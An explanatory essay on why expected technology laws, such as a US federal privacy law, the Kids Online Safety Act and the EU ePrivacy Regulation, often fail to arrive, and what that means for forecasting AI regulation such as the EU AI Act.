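# Why expected technology regulation often fails to arrive, and what that means for AI governance forecasts

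## What does it mean for a technology rule to arrive?

In early 2019, many American lawyers and lawmakers expected Congress to pass a comprehensive federal privacy law that year, which would cover most companies that handle personal data. Congress still has not passed one.

In September 2019, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Privacy Legislation* (2019) described a "widespread sentiment" that a federal privacy law was coming, which had faded within six months. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) quotes an expert who called the chance of a law before the end of that year "vanishingly small". Companies use expectations about regulation to decide when to hire compliance staff, and a researcher designing safety tests for AI systems may assume that developers will soon have to run them. Whether these plans hold up depends a good deal on what the planner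 meant by "regulation".

A binding rule is a legal requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties. A law's enactment is when lawmakers formally adopt it. Its application date is when its duties start to bind the people and companies it covers, which can be years after enactment.

### From bill to enforcement in the United States

A federal law, or statute, starts as a bill, which any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce with little effort. Federal and state legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI-related bills in the last few years (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*). A newly introduced bill is therefore weak evidence that a law will follow.

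The bill goes to a committee that specialises in its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on. The chair picks which ones get a hearing or a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* explains, a bill that clears its committee joins a list of bills eligible for a vote, and many of them never get one. In the House, leaders of the majority party largely choose what reaches the floor. A simple majority can then pass a bill, unless the leaders use a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires two thirds of the votes.

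Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means prolonging the debate, or threatening to, to prevent a final vote. The Senate can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two working days later, and if three fifths agree (usually 60 of the 100 senators), at most 30 more hours of consideration remain. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. In practice, a contested bill thus needs 60 votes to end debate, and it may need them twice, because opponents can also filibuster the motion to take the bill up.

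Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which rarely happens. All this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. If a bill has passed the House but is still waiting in the Senate when that Congress ends, it lapses, and its supporters must introduce a new one.

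Congress often leaves the details of a law to a federal agency, whose regulations bind companies as firmly as the statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* sets out the usual steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It then revises the text and publishes a final rule, which generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. Before each publication, a White House office reviews any significant rule, partly to check that it fits the president's policy preferences, so a change of president during the process can stop a rule. After the final rule is published, a court can strike it down, for instance because the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Congress can also overturn the rule through a fast-track resolution, or leave it in place and forbid the agency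 to spend money on enforcing it.

Enforcement comes last. Somebody in a federal agency or a state attorney general's office has to investigate a company and seek a penalty.

### From proposal to enforcement in the European Union

In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all proposals. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, must then agree on one text in up to three rounds, called readings. *The ordinary legislative procedure*, published by the Council of the EU, gives no time limit for the first reading, so a proposal can remain at that stage indefinitely. At second reading, Parliament and the Council each have three months, which can be extended by one. Negotiators from the three institutions do much of the bargaining in informal meetings called trilogues.

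In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, 86 percent of adopted EU proposals passed at first reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). An earlier count by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) put the average time for such proposals at 15 months, against 37 months for those that needed a second reading. These averages can mislead forecasters because they leave out unfinished proposals, such as one that has been stuck in the Council for six years.

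The form of the law also matters. An EU regulation binds companies directly in every member state. A directive sets a goal that each country must then write into its own law, and this extra stage can delay the rule. Recommendations are not binding, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's guide to EU legislation.

A regulation usually enters into force 20 days after the EU publishes it, but it usually arrives later. *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, a note by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that a regulation in force has legal effects but may not yet be mandatory. It becomes mandatory on its application date, and a single law can have several such dates. National authorities can enforce requirements only from the date they apply, according to European Commission guidance on product rules.

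The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, shows how far apart these dates can be. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, except the general application date, which the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists as unchanged by this year's amendments.

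| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a provisional deal |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date |
| 2 December 2027 | Application date for stand-alone high-risk systems, moved from 2 August 2026 |
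| 2 August 2028 | Application date for high-risk systems built into products |

The EU AI Act took 37 months to get from proposal to final approval. Its duties for companies selling stand-alone high-risk systems will start to apply 42 months after that approval.

Part of that wait is for technical standards. The Act sets general requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, and leaves the engineering detail to standards written by two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Companies need not follow the standards, but one that does gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies with the Act. The European Commission calls the standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty", and when the two bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, it argued for giving companies more time. The late standards thus helped delay the Act's binding duties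 for thousands of firms.

### Preemption

American states make their own laws, which complicates any forecast about federal ones. A federal law preempts state law when it removes the states' power to make or enforce their own rules on the same matter.

From 1 January 2027, Delaware's privacy law will require the companies it covers to run checks on the outside parties to whom they pass personal data. The law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026) describes this duty as unique to Delaware. If Congress then passed a national privacy law without the duty, Delaware's requirement would still apply as long as the national law set only a minimum standard. But if the national law barred states from going further, Delaware could no longer enforce the requirement, and its residents would lose a protection because federal regulation had arrived. Hawaiʻi's Office of Consumer Protection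 objected on these grounds to the SECURE Data Act, a Republican privacy bill, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

So Congress could act as predicted and leave companies with either more rules or fewer. Each of the three main privacy proposals that Quinlan describes has also faced disputes over preemption. These disputes are one reason the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, only older statutes for particular fields such as health care and financial services.

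### Six ways for a rule not to arrive

The simplest way for a rule to fail to arrive is that nobody enacts it. New York's 2019 privacy bill would have let consumers sue companies and required businesses to act in their customers' best interests. It was still in committee when the session ended that June (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2019).

Lawmakers may also enact a rule later than people expected or needed it. In National Journal's *How the Fight Over a Privacy Bill Could Drag On for Years* (2019), Ernesto Falcon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, recalled that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 took six years to pass despite broad agreement that the country needed it. A late law can still work if the problem hasn't changed, but when a technology changes quickly, the law may govern products that nobody sells any more.

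Postponement means lawmakers delay the start date of a law they have already passed. Outsiders can easily miss this because the law is not repealed, but a company that had to meet a requirement by August 2026 now has until December 2027.

A rule can also be weakened before it passes. The Texas Privacy Protection Act began as a broad bill that gave people the right to have their personal data deleted and to stop its sale. The version the governor signed in June 2019 instead updated the state's rules on reporting data breaches and set up a 15-member council to study privacy. A forecast that Texas would pass a privacy act in 2019 would have been correct, even though consumers gained almost nothing from the law.

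Governments can also repeal or replace a rule. It is hard to judge from the label alone how much has changed, because a replacement can keep most of the original rule. In 1993, for example, President Clinton replaced President Reagan's 1981 order on White House review of agency rules but kept much of the review system.

Finally, a rule can apply in full but go unenforced, or be enforced too weakly to change behaviour. Several states give consumers the right to stop companies from selling their data. Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion* reports that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has asked state regulators to act together against companies that selectively ignore these opt-out requests.

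More than one of these can happen to the same law. The amendments that moved the AI Act's high-risk dates also eased requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They made part of the law stricter, too, by banning some further AI practices.

### What "regulation is coming" claims

Someone who predicts regulation is usually claiming four things: that a binding rule will exist, that it will apply by a certain time, that it will have a certain strength, and that an authority will enforce it. Some of these claims can prove true while others prove false. When negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, the Council announced that the Act "should apply from 2026". It was right about the Act and its general date but wrong about the high-risk duties, which were the part many companies needed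 to plan for.

The 2019 privacy forecasts mostly covered the first two claims. Senator Roger Wicker wanted a federal law in place by the end of that year. Metaverse Law's *Privacy Law Forecast for 2019*, a privacy lawyer's outlook, put the chance that Congress would pass a bill at 60 percent. Neither the date nor the percentage indicated what the law would contain, and the politicians who wanted one disagreed sharply about that. One senior Republican senator wanted a "light touch", while Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told National Journal that anything Congress did had to be stronger than California's law. A reader who accepted the 60 percent, and thought a strong law as likely as a weak one if Congress passed anything, would have put the chance of a strong law at 30 percent, before considering enforcement.

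Forecasts also go wrong by mixing up instruments that differ in who makes them and whom they bind.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Does it bind companies? | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Yes | A later statute or a court ruling |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, under powers from a statute | Yes, as firmly as a statute | A new rule, a court, or Congress |
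| Executive order | The president | Mostly indirectly: it directs federal agencies, which can use only the powers they have | A later order, a court, or Congress |
| State law | A state legislature, normally with the governor's signature | Yes, if they fall within its scope | Repeal, a court, or federal preemption |
| Voluntary commitment | The company itself | No | The company's own decision |

Executive orders and voluntary commitments are the hardest to classify, because they can arrive within weeks and look like regulation in a headline. An order telling agencies to study AI risks or draft rules about them creates no duty for developers until an agency issues a binding rule. A company faces no penalty simply for breaking its own safety pledge, although a consumer-protection agency might treat a false public promise as deception.

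People who watch only Congress make the opposite error and undercount technology rules, because they miss state laws. In 2019, many observers also expected several states to copy California's privacy law that year, but none did, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. They were wrong only about the timing. By Wiley's count, nearly half of the states will have a comprehensive privacy law by 2027, with new laws taking effect in Louisiana, Oklahoma and Alabama.

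## Which predicted digital rules never came?

Between 2017 and 2026, lawmakers in Washington and Brussels proposed digital rules in five areas, and serious backers thought these rules could plausibly become law. None had done so by the US elections of November 2026. The proposed federal privacy law is the best documented, because lawyers and journalists wrote down what they expected and why.

### The privacy law expected in 2019

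Two other privacy laws set off the American debate in 2018. In May, the EU began to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost every organisation that handles personal data. In June, California enacted its Consumer Privacy Act. It would bind most large consumer companies in the country from January 2020, because nearly all of them have Californian customers.

In September 2019, Davis Wright Tremaine gave four reasons why so many people had expected Congress to pass a broad privacy law. The online economy had survived the GDPR, so such a law seemed workable. Data breaches and worries about the political influence of online platforms had angered members of both parties. Large companies, most visibly Apple, had endorsed a federal law, and California had set a deadline.

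The deadline was the most interesting of the four because it gave companies a reason to want Congress to act, as long as the federal law overrode the state ones. Companies that oppose a bill usually have the advantage, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one and leaves them with no new duties. But if they blocked the federal bill, they would still face California's law, and perhaps others like it.

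Many lawmakers wanted a federal privacy law, but they agreed on little about what it should contain. *Congress Begins Consideration of Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation*, a February 2019 client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, counted at least eight federal proposals in a year, with hearings due in both chambers that month. Senator Marco Rubio's bill would have overridden state privacy laws, while Senator Brian Schatz's expressly left them alone. Rubio's bill would also have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, write the rules if Congress failed to act within two years.

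The written forecasts were more cautious than the general mood. Stoller (2018), in *2019 Outlook*, a Bloomberg Law article from that December, thought Congress would likely make "an ambitious effort" to pass a broad law, which is a forecast of an attempt rather than of passage. *Could a Federal Data Privacy Law be a Reality in 2019?*, written by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs for the National Law Review, called it "quite possible" that Congress would pursue a law but doubted that a divided Congress would make progress. Metaverse Law's outlook was unusual in giving a figure for passage, 60 percent. The "widespread sentiment" that a law was coming is Davis Wright Tremaine's own description of the mood, not a survey result. Someone skimming headlines that winter could easily have mistaken predictions that Congress would try to pass a law for predictions that it would succeed.

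Around the same time, the law professor Daniel Solove, writing on his company's blog TeachPrivacy, called the odds of a comprehensive privacy law "fairly low". He noted that Congress had passed few major privacy laws since 2000. A comprehensive law would require it to settle a dozen hard questions, and Solove thought it could barely compromise on one. He expected preemption to be especially difficult, because representatives of large states such as California would not want their states to lose the power to regulate. The optimists had relied on a year of news, and Solove's forecast, based on two decades of congressional behaviour, proved correct.

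By the summer recess of 2019 the effort had stalled. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the two main disputes were whether the federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that broke it. The deadline had also become less pressing, because no other state had copied California and California's law let consumers sue only over data breaches. The firm suggested that companies might rather live with that law than accept whatever federal law Democrats would vote for.

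In *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?*, Cameron Kerry (2024), a privacy specialist at the Brookings Institution, recalled admitting in 2019 to being "ridiculously optimistic". Kerry knew that legislators were still talking and could see ways for them to agree, and later described this as projecting "scenarios of the possible". Knowing how lawmakers could agree is useful, but it doesn't show how likely they are to do so.

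Kerry also predicted in 2019, more accurately, that California's law could become an obstacle to a federal law that overrode it without offering stronger protection. California's law became such an obstacle in 2022.

### Three federal bills, each stopping sooner

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closer to passing than any other attempt. That spring, Senate negotiators were at an impasse. Then, "without warning" in Kerry's account, a private agreement between two senators helped restart talks among the four leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees. House Democrat Frank Pallone, House Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Senate Republican Roger Wicker reached a deal, but Democrat Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee, did not join.

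Their bill would have limited most companies to collecting the data they reasonably needed to provide what a customer had asked for. It would have let individuals sue, which many Republicans disliked, and overridden most state privacy laws, which many Democrats disliked.

Pallone introduced the bill on 21 June 2022, and a House subcommittee approved it two days later. On 20 July the full Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 in favour, according to its *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022). The two votes against came from Californian Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. Bloomberg Law's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* (2022) noted that no comprehensive privacy bill had cleared a House committee before. After talking with House leaders, Jan Schakowsky, who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters she hoped the full House would vote the following week.

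The House never held that vote. In August, California's privacy regulator wrote to House leaders to oppose the bill. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) argued that the bill would significantly weaken the protections Californians already had. On 1 September, Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said the bill did not "guarantee the same essential consumer protections" as her state's law, as Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022) reported. She would not bring it to a vote as it stood.

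Changing the bill to suit Pelosi would have lost votes elsewhere. Duball reported in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* that two Republicans on the committee had said they would reconsider their support if anyone altered the preemption terms, and that McMorris Rodgers called one national standard essential. Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, told Duball that the bill would struggle even if the House passed it, because Cantwell opposed it in the Senate. Pelosi's refusal stopped the bill, but it might have failed in the Senate under a different Speaker.

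ProPublica's *H.R.8152* (2022), a log of official actions on the bill, ends on 30 December 2022, when the committee filed its formal report and the bill became eligible for a House vote. The log contains no floor vote, and that Congress ended four days later. Quinlan is therefore mistaken in writing that the bill failed to advance out of committee. The error matters for forecasting because a bill that stalls in committee usually lacks support there, but this one had nearly all the committee's support and still failed. The case is a reason not to treat a lopsided committee vote as strong evidence that a bill will pass.

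In March 2024 Kerry saw no comprehensive privacy bill coming and little sign that legislators were putting effort into one. Within weeks Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. Kerry had misjudged the chances of a bill, but was right to doubt that one would become law.

A House subcommittee approved the draft in May, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*. The sponsors then cut the draft's civil-rights protections and its rules on automated decisions, which should have made it easier for Republicans to support. They introduced the revised text as a bill on 25 June, two days before the full committee was due to vote on it (Hunton, 2024).

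On 27 June, minutes before the committee was due to meet, a Republican staff member told those in the room, including reporters from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the meeting was off. Eshoo and another committee member found out when the public did. The night before, the House Republican leaders, Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise, had reportedly met the committee's Republicans without their chair, McMorris Rodgers, and Scalise had explained his objections to the bill. Many Republicans on the committee still opposed letting individuals sue. Axios (2024) called the bill "all but dead", and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

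House Republicans wrote the third bill alone. Their working group, set up in February 2025, produced the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced in April 2026. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republican. The bill would let people delete their data and refuse targeted advertising. It would not let them sue, and it would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). Those terms matched the Republican position on the two questions that had divided the parties since 2019 and left Democrats with little reason to vote for the bill.

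At a subcommittee hearing in June, Republicans argued that state privacy laws, by then in force in 22 states, confused businesses and left other Americans unprotected. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported Pallone's reply that the bill would stop Maryland from protecting its residents against the sale of their sensitive information. Two Republicans also had doubts about how consent would work in practice. The committee has not voted on the bill. In July, Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026) found that the bill had no timetable and that neither party in the Senate treated comprehensive privacy as an immediate priority.

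The first of the three bills cleared a full committee, the second cleared only a subcommittee, and the third has had only a hearing. Meanwhile, more states have passed their own privacy laws. Each new law gives businesses another reason to want a single national standard, but as Kerry pointed out, it also gives that state's members of Congress something to defend.

The SECURE Data Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both, and Pallone is in line to chair the House committee again. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) lists federal privacy legislation among the possible priorities of the new Congress. Readers who remember 2019 may want stronger evidence that a law will pass. Democratic control removes one obstacle, since Republicans will no longer be able to block a private right to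 sue in committee. But the Californian objection came from Democrats, Republican senators can still filibuster, and President Trump can still veto a bill.

### Children's online safety

Supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act have had better grounds for confidence than the privacy advocates. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first introduced it in 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would legally require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, such as eating disorders or depression. By February 2024 more than 60 senators had co-sponsored it, enough to end a filibuster, and Kerry thought this opened the way to Senate passage. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 that July.

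The bill then died in the House, where Republican leaders opposed it. Speaker Johnson worried that the duty of care could "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. Civil-liberties groups shared the concern, expecting platforms to remove lawful material, including pages on being gay or on healthy eating, to avoid large fines if a regulator judged it harmful.

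The most definite prediction came from Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. At a rally organised by grieving parents on 12 May 2026, he promised that the bill would pass both chambers and "get signed into law this year", according to Captain Compliance (2026), a compliance company's blog. Cruz could decide when his committee voted, but he had much less influence over the House.

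The following month, on 29 June, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes its own version of the Senate's bill, by 267 votes to 117. It used a fast procedure that requires two thirds of the votes, which meant 256 that day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, described the vote as the full House's first on the question.

The vote followed a compromise between Pallone and the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie. An earlier draft had cleared the committee in March on a party-line vote. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the compromise added privacy protections for minors and let states keep or pass stricter laws. The compromise still had no duty of care. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" against listed harms, including sexual exploitation and drug sales.

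The Senate sponsors rejected the House's changes as "hollow reforms" in the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved their own bill, which included the duty of care, by voice vote. The bill had 75 co-sponsors, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that lawmakers would still have to reconcile it with the House bill.

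Josh Golin of the child-advocacy group Fairplay told The Record that the House and Senate were closer than ever to agreement. They had settled the preemption dispute and how much a platform must know about a user's age before it is liable, with the House accepting a tougher test based on what a platform ought to know. But John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a position on it, thought the duty of care had always been the real source of friction and that "everyone's dug in". Perrino's view seems stronger, because the chambers settled the easier disputes first, and that progress is weak evidence that they can agree on the duty of care.

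Congress was also short of time. In late July, Duball counted 33 working days left in 2026 on which both chambers would be sitting. A contested Senate vote would take several days of floor time, which the majority leader, John Thune, might not want to give up. Blackburn had also tied her bill to a wider AI package that would preempt some state laws, and a White House meeting on 20 July ended without the president's endorsement.

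A narrower measure got further in the Senate. In March 2026, senators passed an update to the 1998 law on children's data by unanimous consent. The update would extend protections for children under 13 to teenagers up to 16, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House had its own version.

Some advocates hoped the November elections would change the House leaders' minds before the session ended. Bracy's article, published the day after the elections, listed children's online safety as a possible priority for 2027. If the chambers do not agree on one text by early January, both versions will lapse, although the Senate once voted 91 to 3 for the idea and would presumably pass it again readily.

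### Self-driving cars

In 2017, carmakers and technology companies wanted a federal law on self-driving cars, and both parties in Congress seemed ready to pass one. Federal safety standards were written for cars with human drivers, and states had begun to make their own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would have required companies to submit safety assessments to the federal road-safety agency. In return, it would have barred states from setting their own standards for vehicle design and performance, and eventually let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet existing standards, up from 2,500.

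A House committee approved the bill 54 to 0 in July 2017, and the full House passed it in September without a recorded vote. A Senate committee approved a similar bill that October, also without a recorded vote. Supporters reasonably expected a law within months.

But a group of Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein of California, thought the Senate bill was too weak on safety and refused to let it pass by unanimous consent. Their case grew stronger in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Trial lawyers and some senators also objected that companies could use contract terms to keep injured passengers out of court. The sponsors offered changes and, at the end of the year, tried to attach the bill to must-pass spending legislation. They failed, and both bills lapsed in January 2019. House Republicans were proposing another bill under the same name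 in early 2026.

The accident did not lead to stricter federal rules either. The bill would have created federal duties but also removed state powers, so some safety advocates counted its failure as a win.

### Self-preferencing by large platforms

A platform engages in self-preferencing when it favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it, for example by ranking them higher in search results. In 2020 a House subcommittee finished a 16-month investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and in June 2021 members of both parties introduced bills based on its findings. One of them, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have banned most self-preferencing by the largest platforms.

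The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill that month by 24 votes to 20. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version by 16 to 6, with several Republicans in favour. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, told supporters to expect a vote by early summer. In June the lead sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, said she had the votes.

Schumer never called the vote. Several Democrats asked for changes because they feared that platforms could be sued for removing hateful or false posts. Others did not want to take a difficult vote before the midterm elections. The companies and their trade groups spent heavily against the bill. Nobody can now check Klobuchar's count of 60 votes, but it would have had to include senators who had never publicly supported the bill. The bill lapsed in January 2023. Its sponsors brought it back later that year, and it lapsed again without a floor vote.

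### The EU's ePrivacy Regulation

In January 2017 the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of communications. The directive had been written for telephone companies. The regulation would have covered services such as WhatsApp and Gmail, tightened the rules on online tracking, and carried fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

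The Commission wanted the ePrivacy Regulation to apply from 25 May 2018, the same day as the GDPR. This made sense because the EU had already adopted the GDPR and the two laws were meant to fit together. But 16 months was very little time for a contested law to pass and for companies to prepare for it. The date was closer to a target than a forecast, but many companies had to plan around it.

The European Parliament settled its position on the proposed ePrivacy Regulation by October 2017, but the Council took until February 2021. Governments disagreed over how far publishers and advertisers could track their readers, and over whether police could require companies to store records of people's communications. The first reading has no time limit, so nothing forced them to decide. Negotiations with Parliament began in 2021 but produced no agreement. In February 2025 the Commission announced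 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated by newer technology and other laws.

The 2002 directive still governs cookies and the confidentiality of messages in the EU. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving some of the cookie rules into the GDPR as part of a larger package to simplify digital law.

### Where each proposal stopped

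These cases were selected because they failed, so they cannot by themselves give a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has happened in comparable past cases. Calculating one would also require the predicted rules that did arrive and the many proposals that nobody expected to pass. The cases still show how far a proposal can get before it fails. Pelosi, the House Republican leaders and Schumer each stopped a bill by declining to schedule its next vote, after it had won a committee vote or a full chamber's approval.

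| Proposed rule | Year predicted | Furthest stage reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal privacy law: the 2019 effort | 2018–2019 | Committee hearings | No bill passed either chamber |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | 2022 | Approved 53–2 by a House committee and placed on the House calendar | Lapsed in January 2023 without a floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act | 2024 | Draft approved by a House subcommittee | Lapsed in January 2025 |
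| SECURE Data Act | 2026, as unlikely to pass that year | Subcommittee hearing | In committee; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| Kids Online Safety Act | 2024 and 2026 | Passed the Senate in 2024; the House passed a weaker version in 2026 | Chambers divided over the duty of care; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| Self-driving car bills | 2017 | Passed the House; approved by a Senate committee | Lapsed in January 2019 |
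| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | 2021–2022 | Approved by committees in both chambers | Lapsed in January 2023, and again in January 2025 |
| EU ePrivacy Regulation | 2017, to apply from May 2018 | Negotiations between Parliament and Council | Withdrawn in 2025 |

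## Which digital rules did come, and why?

Congress passed two notable digital laws in 2025. The EU's GDPR began to apply on the date its lawmakers had set two years earlier. The table shows how long eight successful laws took. The GDPR dates come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation.

| Law | Proposed | Enacted | Main duties apply | Months from proposal to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
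| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US) | July 1997 | October 1998 | October 2000 | 39 |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (US) | July 1998 | October 1998 | April 2000 | 21 |
| GDPR (EU) | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 76 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | September 2017, as a ballot measure | June 2018 | January 2020 | 28 |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | December 2020 | October 2022 | February 2024 | 38 |
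| Digital Markets Act (EU) | December 2020 | September 2022 | March 2024 | 39 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 23 |
| GENIUS Act, on stablecoins (US) | February 2025 | July 2025 | January 2027 at the latest | 23 at most |

Most companies had at least a year between enactment and the start of their main duties, even under the laws that Congress passed fastest.

### Three broad laws in Europe

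Companies lobbied hard against the GDPR, and members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. But the GDPR had one advantage over the American privacy bills, which was that it replaced a 1995 directive, so every member state already had a privacy law and an authority to enforce it.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that this shifted influence over the draft regulation from corporations to privacy advocates. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, draw a similar conclusion about foreign companies. They argue that when the public is paying attention, EU institutions worry more about their legitimacy, and campaigners can use a foreign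 company's lobbying against it. The European Parliament approved its version of the regulation in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, but national governments did not agree until the end of 2015.

A scandal does not always have this effect. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had misused the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, but the ePrivacy Regulation still failed. By then only the national governments were delaying it. Snowden's revelations probably mattered so much because they changed minds in the institution where companies were winning.

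The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act on the same day in December 2020. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content and to explain why they remove posts. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create. Their duties began early, in August 2023. The Digital Markets Act applies only to a few very large companies, called gatekeepers. It bans self-preferencing, the practice that the failed American Innovation and Choice Online Act targeted.

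The EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act each passed in under two years. Germany had adopted its own law on illegal online content in 2017, and other countries were following, so the Commission could argue that companies would soon face many different national rules. Member states vote on such laws by qualified majority, so a few opposed countries cannot block them. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022 and wanted both deals done before its turn ended.

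### Four narrow laws in Washington

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. In June 1998 the FTC told Congress that 89 percent of the children's websites it had surveyed collected such data. Senators introduced a bill the next month, and Congress attached a version of it to a large spending bill in October. The law barred states from making inconsistent rules, but they had few to defend.

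The Digital Millennium Copyright Act passed the same month because it gave something to both industries that might have fought over it. Film studios and record companies got a ban on breaking copy protection. Internet companies got protection from lawsuits over what their users posted, provided they removed pirated material when a copyright owner complained. The law also carried out two international treaties from 1996. Copyright was already a federal matter, so there was no dispute over preempting state law.

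The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. One of the bill's best-known supporters was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. Meta, TikTok and the First Lady, Melania Trump, also backed it. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe, which is also the main objection to the Kids Online Safety Act. The objection had little effect on this bill, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2.

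The GENIUS Act of 2025 regulates stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold safe assets to back every token. Cryptocurrency companies wanted the law because legal recognition would bring them customers, and they had spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. Earlier stablecoin bills had stalled, partly over whether states or federal regulators should supervise issuers. The law lets issuers with less than $10 billion in tokens choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones. Congress can therefore settle a dispute over state powers when enough of the people involved want the law.

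### A ballot deadline in California

California's 2018 privacy law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer who spent 18 months researching privacy. In *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*, Mactaggart (2019) told the US Senate that the power of large companies made an ordinary bill unlikely to succeed. California also allows ballot initiatives, in which citizens vote directly on a proposed law if enough of them sign a petition. Mactaggart collected 629,000 signatures, and the state required 366,000.

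Alastair Mactaggart spent $3.2 million on California's privacy ballot measure, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*. Technology companies contributed $1 million to oppose it, then decided they did not want to campaign publicly against privacy.

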